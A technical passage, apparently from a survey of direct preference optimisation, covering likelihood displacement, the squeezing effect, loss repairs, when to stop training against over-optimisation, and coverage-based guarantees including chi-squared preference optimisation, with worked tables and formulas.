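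These results seem to contradict *More is Less*, where pairs built from a model's own answers produced the safest models. A likely reason is that Wang, Chen and colleagues took the best and worst of several answers, so their pairs were more likely to contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, while Razin and colleagues had only two answers to choose from. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a developer can work around the uncertainty by sampling more answers per prompt and dropping any safety pair whose two answers are of the same kind.

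### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a different account of where the probability goes. Their starting point is the downward push on the rejected answer. In a model that trains its logits directly, a step of size $\eta$ against token $l$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_l = -\eta(1-\pi_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i \ \text{ for every other token } i.$$

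Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most likely of those tokens gains the most. The table shows the effect of a single step with $\eta = 1$ on four tokens, in two cases with the same starting point. The step pushes down the least likely token in the first case and the most likely token in the second.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
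|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

D could fall by only one percentage point, but pushing it down raised A by ten points, mostly taken from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token is already unlikely and one other token dominates, which is common when the rejected answers come from another model. Pushing down A instead, which the model might well have sampled itself, spreads the probability over the alternatives.

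DPO's weight on a pair depends on the margin, not on how unlikely the rejected answer is, so DPO can keep pushing hard against an answer whose probability is already very low. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same problem in models that handle images as well as text, and attributes it to rejected answers that are already easy for the model to rule out. The loss on such pairs is small, but DPO's weighting often doesn't reduce the rejected answer's contribution to the gradient enough.

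To look for squeezing in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. During training, they measured the probability of both answers in each pair and of many other answers, including rephrasings of both. All of these probabilities fell during DPO. The probability of chosen answers fell more slowly than that of their rephrasings, and the probability of those rephrasings fell more slowly than that of rephrasings of rejected answers, so the model was learning the preference. The lost probability moved to the model's most likely tokens. At each position in the chosen answer, the researchers recorded the most likely next token, whether or not it matched the answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

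Eight passes is far more than most developers use, and the measurement follows the text of the chosen answer instead of letting the model write freely. The result is still good evidence that the model became more certain of its first choices. The suggestion that this certainty leads to repetitive text is plausible but less well supported.

Squeezing alone cannot explain likelihood displacement. The squeezing argument relies on a simplified model in which the hidden embedding is fixed. Razin and colleagues prove that in this model the upward push on the chosen token always outweighs the squeeze, so the token's probability never falls. It can fall when the embedding also changes, as in the example with "No" and "Never".

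The two accounts also lead to different advice. If squeezing is the main problem, a developer should draw rejected answers from the model itself. But the model generated both answers in every refusal pair, and displacement was still severe because the answers were too similar. Both effects can occur in one run, so developers still need to check on-policy pairs for similarity.

### When a fall is harmless

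Some fall in the chosen answers is simple arithmetic. The reference model has often learned to imitate the chosen answers during SFT, and in that case they look like ordinary samples from it. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average log-ratio of the chosen answers is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big),$$

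which is zero if the policy has not changed and negative if it has. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good wordings half the time each, and training shifts this to 90% and 10%. The average log-probability of the chosen answers falls by 0.51, although every answer is as good as before.

In their summarisation experiments, win rates at first rose as the chosen answers became less likely, and declined only after the likelihood had fallen further. They found the same pattern when they compared quality with KL divergence. The argument is weaker when a judge has picked each chosen answer as the best of several samples. Such answers are better than the reference model's average, so a policy that learns from them has room to make them more likely.

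Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether developers should try to keep the chosen answers likely. They trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings of each, and used a reward model to compare the results with answers from other chatbots. The best models assigned middling probability to the chosen answers, and the widest gap in probability between chosen and rejected answers did not give the best quality either.

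Factual recall, however, was better in models that kept the chosen answers more likely, as measured on two sets of trivia and search questions. Models that let the probability of those answers fall somewhat gave more varied output and, up to a point, won more comparisons. This is one way a single DPO run can raise a chat score and lower a knowledge score. How far the chosen probability should fall therefore depends on which score matters more to the developer. The evidence is a correlation across training settings, and settings that lower the chosen probability also change the model more in other respects.

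### What the repairs change

The most common fix is the SFT term that NVIDIA and Yuan added to the DPO loss, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. Under certain assumptions, this term provably limits over-optimisation, but $\lambda$ has to be tuned. In the refusal experiment, the best value was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. The term also teaches the model to imitate the chosen answers, including their faults. Shi and colleagues found that the term made little difference to quality when it left the probability of the chosen answers unchanged, and that raising this probability too far made quality worse.

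DPO-Positive, a method from Pal and colleagues, leaves the loss alone until the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. It then subtracts a penalty from the log-ratio gap $h$:

$$h - \lambda\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

Shi and colleagues describe the method correctly in words, but their printed formula compares the chosen answer with the rejected one instead of with the reference model. Implementing that formula would penalise the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, which DPO is meant to increase. DPO-Positive penalises every fall in the chosen answer's probability, including harmless ones.

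Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push on the rejected answer instead. They multiply its implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - f\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

When two answers are so alike that training can only raise or lower their probabilities together, raising both reduces the loss if $f$ is below 1, but not in ordinary DPO.

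The table applies these losses, with beta set to 0.1, to the earlier worked example. In one model, the chosen answer ended at a probability of 0.04 and the rejected answer at 0.02. In the other, they ended at 0.01 and 0.005.

| Loss | Chosen up, rejected down | Both down |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.626 | 0.626 |
| DPO with SFT term, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.948 | 1.087 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.626 | 0.693 |
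| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 0.643 | 0.676 |

All three repairs give a lower loss to the model that kept the chosen answer likely. With $\lambda$ at 2, the other model's DPO-Positive loss is 0.693, the same as before training.

Yang and colleagues prove that DPO-Shift involves a trade-off. Compared with a step of DPO, a step of their method changes the chosen log-probability by $(1-f)u_1$ and a smoothed measure of how many pairs the model ranks correctly by $(1-f)u_2$. The first term, $u_1$, is positive when the chosen and rejected answers pull the model's parameters in similar directions. On UltraFeedback, with a Llama model after SFT, this was true of 71% of pairs, while $u_2$ was negative for 82%. A smaller $f$ therefore protects the chosen answers better but teaches the preference less well, and they recommend values close to 1. They report better results than DPO on MT-Bench and in a win-rate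 test. Like the SFT term and DPO-Positive, DPO-Shift acts only on answers in the pairs. Protecting an ability that no pair exercises requires other examples, such as those used in the continued SFT training that preserved maths scores in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

Other fixes leave the DPO loss unchanged. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable when DPO began lowering their probability. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with one trained the usual way. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. With safety data, this method would train a model to write harmful answers and rely on DPO to remove them, which is hard to recommend. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2026 conference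 paper, changes the optimiser. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each update from a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training away from solutions that small changes would spoil. The paper treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as one phenomenon, so success against squeezing would not guarantee protection from pairs that are too similar.

Of these remedies, only filtering out pairs with similar answers removes the cause found in the refusal experiment. It leaves less training data, and Razin and colleagues have not shown that it helps with general chat, where displacement is often harmless. It is sensible to try filtering first for safety pairs and others where only a few answers are acceptable, and to add a small SFT term if the chosen answers still become less probable.

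### What to log

Training software often plots the margin, which can be the same whether the chosen answer's probability has doubled or halved. It is better to plot the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, for both training and held-out pairs, alongside the reference model's values. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length makes long and short answers comparable. Separate curves for different kinds of pair also help, because a rise on ordinary chat pairs can hide a fall on refusal pairs.

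If the probability of the chosen answers rises and that of the rejected ones falls, the pairs are having the intended effect. If both fall, the curves alone don't show whether the probability has gone to good answers or bad ones. Shi and colleagues suggest also measuring the total probability and the entropy of the model's ten most likely next tokens. Entropy is high when the ten are about equally likely. With DPO and IPO, entropy rose at first and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in quality. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising while the total probability of the ten tokens shrank, and the output became more random. Both measurements take almost no extra computation once the log-probabilities are available, but they too describe only the shape of the distribution.

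Sampling the model's answers is the only way to find out what it now writes. A fixed set of prompts, sampled every few dozen steps, should include unsafe requests, factual questions and other tasks that the preference pairs don't cover. Short runs need more frequent sampling, since the refusal experiment lasted only about a dozen updates. One answer to each of 200 unsafe requests gives a refusal rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to detect a fall from 74% to 33%.

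## Deciding when to stop training

The last checkpoint of a training run is often not the best model. DPO usually improves a model's answers at first, but over-optimisation can then make them worse, as DPO's inventors suspected in 2023. Developers control how far the model moves from the reference model mainly through beta, the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) and the number of updates.

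### How quality rises and falls

Much of the evidence comes from the models that Rafailov and colleagues trained to summarise Reddit posts for their 2024 paper on over-optimisation. They used three sizes of model, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Each training run made one pass through 92,000 preference pairs, using one of three losses (DPO, IPO or the hinge loss SLiC) and one of seven values of beta. At several points in training, each model summarised 256 new posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those in the dataset.

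With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. When beta was low enough to let the policy move far, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models had their highest win rates a quarter of the way through the pass, after about 180 updates, the first 150 of which were learning-rate warmup. The team saved only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak may have come earlier.

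The smallest model moved furthest from its reference model, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. Larger models declined less, and the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. IPO also kept the KL divergence lower than DPO did at the same beta, although beta has a slightly different meaning in the two losses. A win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 points, so the repeated pattern is better evidence than any single checkpoint. The same pattern appeared in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data.

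Larger models also get worse if training continues too long. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Win rates against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. The peak came much later than in the summarisation runs, perhaps because they trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, and left the original parameters fixed. Because the timing of the peak varies so much, a fixed number of passes is a poor stopping rule.

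### A curve for over-optimisation

KL divergence, which a developer can estimate from a sample of the policy's answers, is a better scale than training time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a formula that relates this distance to quality in RLHF. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised policies against those, and measured how the gold score changed. With reinforcement learning, the gain over the starting model followed

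$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score and found that the formula also described DPO, IPO and SLiC well.

The curve peaks where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*.$$

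Suppose a fit to win rates gives $a = 12$ and $b = 5$, in percentage points. The gain is largest at a distance $d$ of $e^{1.4}$, or 4.06, which is a KL divergence of 16.4. The gain there is 20.3 points, compared with 19.3 at half that KL divergence and 18.7 at twice it. The gain falls to zero when $d$ reaches $e^{2.4}$, a KL divergence of about 120, and beyond that the model is worse than the starting one.

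Because the top of the curve is flat, stopping somewhat early gives a result only slightly below the peak, and it leaves less time for abilities outside the preference data to change. The peak is hard to predict from early checkpoints because its position depends exponentially on $a/b$. In the example, a 10% error in that ratio would put the predicted best KL divergence anywhere from 10 to 27.

The formula summarises measurements, and other curves can fit them too. Its slope at zero is infinite, so it can't be right at the start of training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in $d$ fitted their win rates about as well. Gao and colleagues had used a quadratic for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and a reward model picks one. If a quadratic and the logarithmic curve both start at zero and have the same peak, they are close near that peak. The quadratic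 then returns to zero at twice the best distance, and the logarithmic curve at 2.7 times.

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the gold score depended on the KL divergence reached, whatever the weight on the KL penalty, so a stronger penalty acted like stopping earlier. If this held exactly for DPO, one run with many checkpoints could replace several runs with different betas. But Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to other settings. A DPO model held close to its reference model also relies more on answer length. For both reasons, trying a few betas is still worthwhile.

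### How far more labels let a model go

More preference data should make it safe to optimise further, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how $a$ and $b$ change with the amount of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how the KL budget $K$, the distance a policy is allowed to move, should grow with the number of labelled comparisons $M$.

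In their simplified model, each possible answer has a reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$, so a higher $p$ means that comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for others. They prove that the average reward can't rise above the reference model's by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

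The best of $m$ independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. If a fraction $p$ of them suit the prompt, the labels can at best identify the top answer among about $2pM$. A policy with a KL budget of $K$ can pick the best of roughly $e^K$ samples. The smaller of $2pM$ and $e^K$ limits the gain, so Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing $K$ in line with $\log(pM)$.

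If $p$ is 0.01 and a developer goes from 10,000 labels to 100,000, $\log(pM)$ rises from 4.6 to 6.9. The KL budget should then grow by half, and the achievable gain by only 22%.

To test the theory, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data, used them to choose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gain in the large model's score. This peak gain grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 95% to 99% of its variation across ten combinations of model size, label noise and selection method. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse, while $\log M$ fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels.

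Only the theory supports the rule for the budget, because the experiments tested the size of the peak gain but not the KL divergence at which it occurred. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and used no human labels, and the rewards in their data were not normally distributed.

The rule doesn't give a KL value for stopping a DPO run. Picking the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 8. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. Someone with ten times as many preference pairs can expect the best checkpoint to be somewhat further from the reference model, but still has to find it by testing.

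### Why loss and pair accuracy are poor guides

In much of machine learning, developers stop training when the loss on held-out examples stops falling. Rafailov and colleagues found that this rule doesn't work for DPO. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy (the share of pairs ranked correctly) was clearly related to the win rate. With IPO, accuracy was weakly related to win rate, but only because larger models did better on both.

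Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, reached a similar conclusion with newer models. They trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on about 259,000 Olmo 3 preference pairs, using at least nine combinations of learning rate and beta for each model. They evaluated the results on four chat tests judged by a model and seven tests with fixed scoring rules. The combination with the lowest held-out loss averaged 0.53 on a scale from 0 for the best combination to 1 for the worst. For the smallest model, that combination was the worst for chat.

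The table shows how well three signals predicted the final ranking of the settings by average test score. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Signal | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower held-out loss, at the same beta | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Higher accuracy on training pairs, at the same beta | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.23 | −0.40 | 0.11 |
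| Test scores after 30% of training | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The figures for loss and accuracy are rough because Mahadik and colleagues tried only a few learning rates at each beta. Even so, pair accuracy worked very well for the two smallest models and failed for the others, so a developer who tested it on a small model could wrongly trust it on a larger one.

Comparing losses across betas is misleading because beta is part of the loss. A policy with a log-ratio gap of 10 on a pair has a loss of 0.64 when beta is 0.01 and 0.51 when beta is 0.04. Held-out loss also heavily weights confident mistakes. One pair with a margin of −5 adds as much loss as seven pairs on which the model is undecided. This may be why, in Barla and colleagues' runs, higher held-out loss went with better win rates, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best. More fundamentally, neither loss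 nor accuracy is computed from anything the model writes.

### Settings depend on the goal, the model and the data

A bad setting can cancel the benefit of DPO. Mahadik and colleagues estimate that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained with the best setting, beat the SFT model in about 73% of chat comparisons. With the worst settings, it did worse than the SFT model.

The best setting also depended on the kind of test. The 8-billion-parameter model did best on chat with a learning rate of $4\times10^{-7}$ and on the fixed-score tests with one ten times higher. These were the lowest and highest rates tried, so the true optima may be further apart. The ranking of settings was mostly similar across the four chat tests but often differed among the other seven, as one would expect of tests that measure different abilities.

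Borrowing settings from another project is risky. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of the nine shared settings for the 4-billion one. When they trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback instead, the best setting for each dataset was the worst for the other. They ran each setting only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

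### Methods that reduce the need to stop

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) adjusts the weight of each preference pair as the policy moves away from the reference model during training. In summarisation tests with a weak KL penalty, the policy settled at a KL divergence of about 30, and win rates did not decline over two passes through the training data. The paper compares the effect to early stopping.

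Barla and colleagues split the preference pairs into two or more parts and train a separate adapter on each. The combined model gives each next token the lowest probability that any adapter gives it, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A token is therefore likely only if every adapter makes it likely. With two or three adapters, depending on the model, win rates rose and then levelled off. Adding more adapters could lower quality because each then had less data.

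All the adapters have to run whenever the model generates text, and the result is not a single model that a developer can train further. The team compared the language models only on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, so it is unknown whether the method also protects factual knowledge or refusals.

### A stopping procedure

Before training, the developer picks a main score and a fixed set of other tests, including some for abilities that the preference pairs don't target, and writes down the largest acceptable drop on each of those tests. A sweep can produce dozens of models, and without limits set in advance, the developer can easily find reasons to accept the one with the best chat score.

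Yuan's standard for preserved abilities suits this purpose if only losses count against a model. A checkpoint passes if the whole 90% interval for the change lies above the limit. The tests need enough questions to keep this interval narrow. If 3% of answers change between right and wrong, a 500-question test gives an interval of about 1.3 points either side of the measured change. That can confirm a loss below 2 points, but not one below 1.

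The sweep can be small. Three learning rates and three betas, centred on a published setting for a similar model and dataset, make nine runs. Training all nine for 30% of the planned updates and finishing only the best two takes as much computation as 4.1 full runs. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, this would have found the best setting for the 4-billion-parameter model. Stopping the runs before 30% is riskier. With UltraFeedback, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's chat ranking of the settings after 20% of training had almost no relationship to the final one, but by 30% the correlation was 0.72. If the best setting is at the edge of the range, the developer needs to extend it.

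Checkpoints are most useful early in the run, when quality may already be at its peak. Testing them took 10% to 20% of computation during the development of *Olmo 3*, and 29% of the total for Mahadik and colleagues. A developer can save money by running short versions of the tests at most checkpoints and the full versions only on the most promising ones.

In this invented example, the limits are losses of 1 point in knowledge and 2 points in refusals of unsafe requests. Brackets show 90% intervals.

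| Updates | KL | Chat win rate | Change in knowledge | Change in refusals | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 58% | −0.1 (−0.4 to +0.2) | 0.0 (−1.3 to +1.3) | Yes |
| 400 | 9 | 63% | −0.4 (−0.7 to −0.1) | −0.4 (−1.7 to +0.9) | Yes |
| 600 | 16 | 65% | −0.9 (−1.2 to −0.6) | −1.2 (−2.5 to +0.1) | No |
| 800 | 24 | 64% | −1.5 (−1.8 to −1.2) | −2.4 (−3.7 to −1.1) | No |

The developer keeps the checkpoint from update 400. At update 600, both measured losses are within the limits, but the true losses could well be larger. The two extra points of chat win rate are also weak evidence of a better model, since a win rate from 800 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

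The chosen model then needs a final test on new prompts, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours models that scored well by luck. If nine equally good models each answered a different set of 256 prompts, the top win rate would be about 4.6 percentage points too high on average. Using the same prompts for every model reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

Many training schedules lower the learning rate to zero by the end of a run, so a checkpoint from the middle differs from the final model of a shorter run. When the best checkpoint comes early, it may be worth repeating the run with a schedule that ends there. This produces a new model, so it has to pass the same tests.

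If no checkpoint both stays within the original limits and improves the main score, the developer can keep those limits and change the preference pairs, mix in SFT examples of the ability that declined, or merge the model with an earlier one.

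## What can be guaranteed from a set of pairs

Tests show how one trained model turned out. A mathematical guarantee applies to every model and dataset that meets its assumptions. Suppose labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for some true reward $r^*$, and let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of the answers that policy $\pi$ gives. A guarantee for preference training then takes this form: after training on $n$ labelled pairs, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

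$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \le \text{a bound that shrinks as } n \text{ grows}.$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi_c$ is a comparison policy, which can be the reference model, an ideal policy or anything in between. The bound limits how far $\hat\pi$ can fall short of $\pi_c$. It is tighter for some comparison policies than for others, depending on which answers the data contains.

### Coverage

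Suppose both answers in every pair come from the reference model, which gives a certain excellent answer once in 1,000 attempts. A set of 5,000 pairs contains 10,000 answers, so this answer appears in about 10 pairs. Ten labels give only a rough idea of its quality. An answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts has a 1% chance of appearing in the set.

The coverage coefficient measures this for a whole policy:

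$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

A lower coefficient $C$ means better coverage. It is 1 for the reference model and 1,000 for a policy that always gives an answer the reference model gives one time in 1,000. In many guarantees, the shortfall is proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. With 5,000 pairs, $\sqrt{C/n}$ is 0.45 for that policy and 0.02 for one that always gives an answer the reference model gives half the time.

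Coverage gets worse quickly as a policy moves away from the reference model. The coverage coefficient is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. A KL divergence of 9, which DPO models can easily reach, therefore means a coefficient of at least 8,100.

With a single-policy guarantee, the pairs only have to cover one good policy well for the trained model to be nearly as good as that policy. An all-policy guarantee depends on how well the pairs cover every policy that the model could learn, including one that always gives some rare, terrible answer. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier proofs that the performance of DPO and PPO depends on all-policy coverage. Both methods favour answers with high estimated rewards, and the estimate can easily be too high for an answer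 that rarely appears in the data. Single-policy guarantees usually require pessimism, which means marking down answers whose reward is uncertain.

### Why the KL penalty is too weak

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to answers for which the learned reward is accurate. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average squared error in the learned reward differences over pairs of answers from the reference model. If the first answer comes from a new policy $\pi$ instead, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average error by $\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}$, where $C(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient. A small coefficient limits the loss of accuracy, but a small KL divergence does not ensure a small coefficient. For example, if a policy gives a one-in-a-million answer 10% of the time and otherwise copies the reference model, its KL divergence is about 1 but its coverage coefficient is about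 10,000.

Huang and colleagues show the consequences in an example with four answers. With 1,000 pairs, the example's reference model gives a safe answer half the time, each of two rare answers once in 2,000 attempts, and a worthless answer the rest of the time. The safe answer has a reward of 0.5. One rare answer has a reward of 1 and the other has 0, but the learner isn't told which is which. There is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. Both possibilities then fit the labels equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one.

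The table shows the policies that this mistake produces under DPO and under chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose.

| Beta | DPO: safe answer | DPO: bad rare answer | DPO: true reward | χPO: safe answer | χPO: bad rare answer | χPO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.0% | 0.2% | 0.37 | 62.3% | 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 86.6% | 12.8% | 0.43 | 95.7% | 0.3% | 0.48 |
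| 0.05 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.02 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.00 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.49 |

At a beta of 0.05, DPO almost always gives an answer that no judge has seen. Both answers in the data become less likely, so a wrong guess about unseen answers may also cause likelihood displacement. χPO's reward stays close to the best the data can support over a wide range of betas, although χPO learns less than DPO when beta is large.

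A well-chosen beta largely fixes DPO's problem in this example. With beta near 0.15, DPO gives the safe answer 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, on which the best answer is only slightly better than the others and a large beta prevents the policy from learning the difference. They prove that for every beta, there is a constant probability of a shortfall at least proportional to $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. For χPO, the shortfall is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the $1/\log n$ bound requires squaring the number of pairs, while halving the $1/\sqrt{n}$ bound requires four times as many.

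### Chi-squared preference optimisation

The chi-squared divergence from the reference model is, apart from constants, the coverage coefficient itself. A penalty of $\beta\,C(\pi)$ therefore grows faster than the possible error in the reward. The error can make a policy look better than it is by about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and however large $C$ becomes,

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} - \beta C \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

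A policy far from the data therefore cannot gain much from errors in the reward. The KL penalty does not guarantee this, because it can stay small even when $C$ is very large.

To turn this into a loss, Huang and colleagues repeat the derivation of DPO with both penalties added together. If $z = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the reward equals $\beta(z + \log z)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair. The new loss therefore differs from DPO's mainly in replacing $\log z$ with $z + \log z$:

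$$-\log\sigma\Big(\text{clip}\big[\beta(z_w + \log z_w) - \beta(z_l + \log z_l)\big]\Big).$$

The clip keeps the margin between plus and minus twice the largest possible reward. The logarithm is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can make an answer's probability exactly zero, and then the policy no longer determines the reward. The logarithm's weight can be any positive number up to 1 without changing the guarantee.

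If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and beta is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely as before. Under the combined penalty, the limit is around 11 times, up to a constant factor.

The extra term also distinguishes the two models in the earlier worked example. DPO gave a loss of 0.626 both to the model that had doubled the chosen answer's probability and to the one that had halved it, while χPO gives the first a loss of 0.559 and the second 0.609. However, $z$ contributes almost nothing once both answers have become very unlikely, so the loss then behaves like DPO's.

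The main theorem has the bound

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi_c)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant, $R$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ limits the differences in implicit reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. The best beta depends on $C(\pi_c)$. A developer who doesn't know it can still get a guarantee, but with $C(\pi_c)$ in place of its square root.

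The theorem assumes that the reference model generated both answers in every pair and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that some setting of the parameters gives exactly the best policy under the combined penalty, and that training finds the global minimum of the loss. The first assumption does not hold for many real datasets, because other models generated the answers.

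Even when the assumptions hold, the bound is too loose to certify a real model. If $\Pi$ includes every setting of 7 billion 16-bit parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 78 billion. With 100,000 pairs, the square root is then at least 880, while rewards might run from 0 to 1. The theorem is more useful for comparing methods, because it shows what makes one more fragile than another.

Huang and colleagues compared the two losses on summaries of forum posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline, with standard errors over three runs.

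| Beta | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting, a beta of 0.05 and one pass, the methods are indistinguishable. A poor choice of beta or training length harms χPO much less. It still lost about 8 points between the second and fourth passes at the higher beta, so choosing a stopping point remains necessary. Part of its advantage at a given beta comes from a stronger penalty, since its policies stayed much closer to the reference model. Small models over-optimise more than large ones, so the difference between the methods may be smaller in larger models.

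The guarantee depends heavily on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Without it, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the natural goal is then the one used in Nash learning, a policy that no other policy beats. Huang and colleagues construct two cases in which the data covers such a policy well, with the reference model's probabilities at least half of the policy's own. No algorithm can do well in both cases, however many pairs it has, because knowing that a policy is unbeaten requires information about all the other policies, including those the data doesn't cover.

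### An SFT loss as a form of pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a different kind of pessimism and arrive at a loss that many developers already use. In their setup, an adversary picks the reward function. It has to fit the labels reasonably well, but it also tries to make the policy look bad compared with some baseline policy $\pi_b$. The learner wants the policy that does best against this adversary:

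$$\max_\pi\min_r\ \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y_0\sim\pi_b}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) + \mathcal{L}(r).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the usual loss for fitting a reward to the labels, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. If an answer is missing from the data, the adversary can give it a low reward without increasing $\mathcal{L}(r)$, so the policy gains nothing by choosing it.

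This problem looks hard to solve, but it simplifies if the maximum and minimum can change places. For a fixed reward, the best policy's average reward minus its KL penalty is $\beta\log Z(x)$, from the derivation of DPO. Subtracting the baseline's reward leaves

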